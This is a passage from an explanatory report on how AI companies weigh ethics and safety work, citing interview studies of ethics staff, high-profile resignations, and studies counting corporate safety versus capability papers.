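In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. They usually had to persuade product teams because they lacked the authority to insist on changes, and the benefits of their work were hard to express in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem could also put their careers at risk, especially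 if they came from a marginalized group.

These accounts fit what happened at Google and Microsoft in 2023, but they do not show that a parent company causes such problems. Jan Leike made a similar complaint in 2024 when he left OpenAI, which had no parent company. The researchers protected their subjects' identities, so readers cannot compare one owner with another. People who agree to talk to researchers about workplace ethics may also be unusually frustrated.

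The interviews also dealt largely with bias and fairness, and took place before companies built most of their current frontier safety teams. More recent evidence from inside the laboratories comes mainly from open letters and people who resigned, such as Alex Turner. These sources can give more detail about decisions than an anonymous interview, but they are even less likely to represent the average employee.

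### Safety research and capability research

The research that companies publish is another sign of their priorities. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), by Nur Ahmed and colleagues, examined more than 6 million papers. It found that most AI companies had published little or nothing on responsible AI, and that the leading ones published far less on it than on conventional AI.

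Oscar Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The companies had published little or nothing on several subjects, including the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, and the researchers saw no strong commercial reason for this to change.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers five companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and six American universities. Ilan Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, about one in eight, as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems, such as bias, in models already in use. Work before release also helps a company sell a more reliable product, so this fits the expectation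 that companies will invest more in precautions their customers value than in those that protect other people.

Counts of papers are a poor measure of effort, however, because companies decide what to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A company that keeps its capability research secret but continues to publish on safety will appear to care more about safety, even if it has not moved any researchers to safety work.
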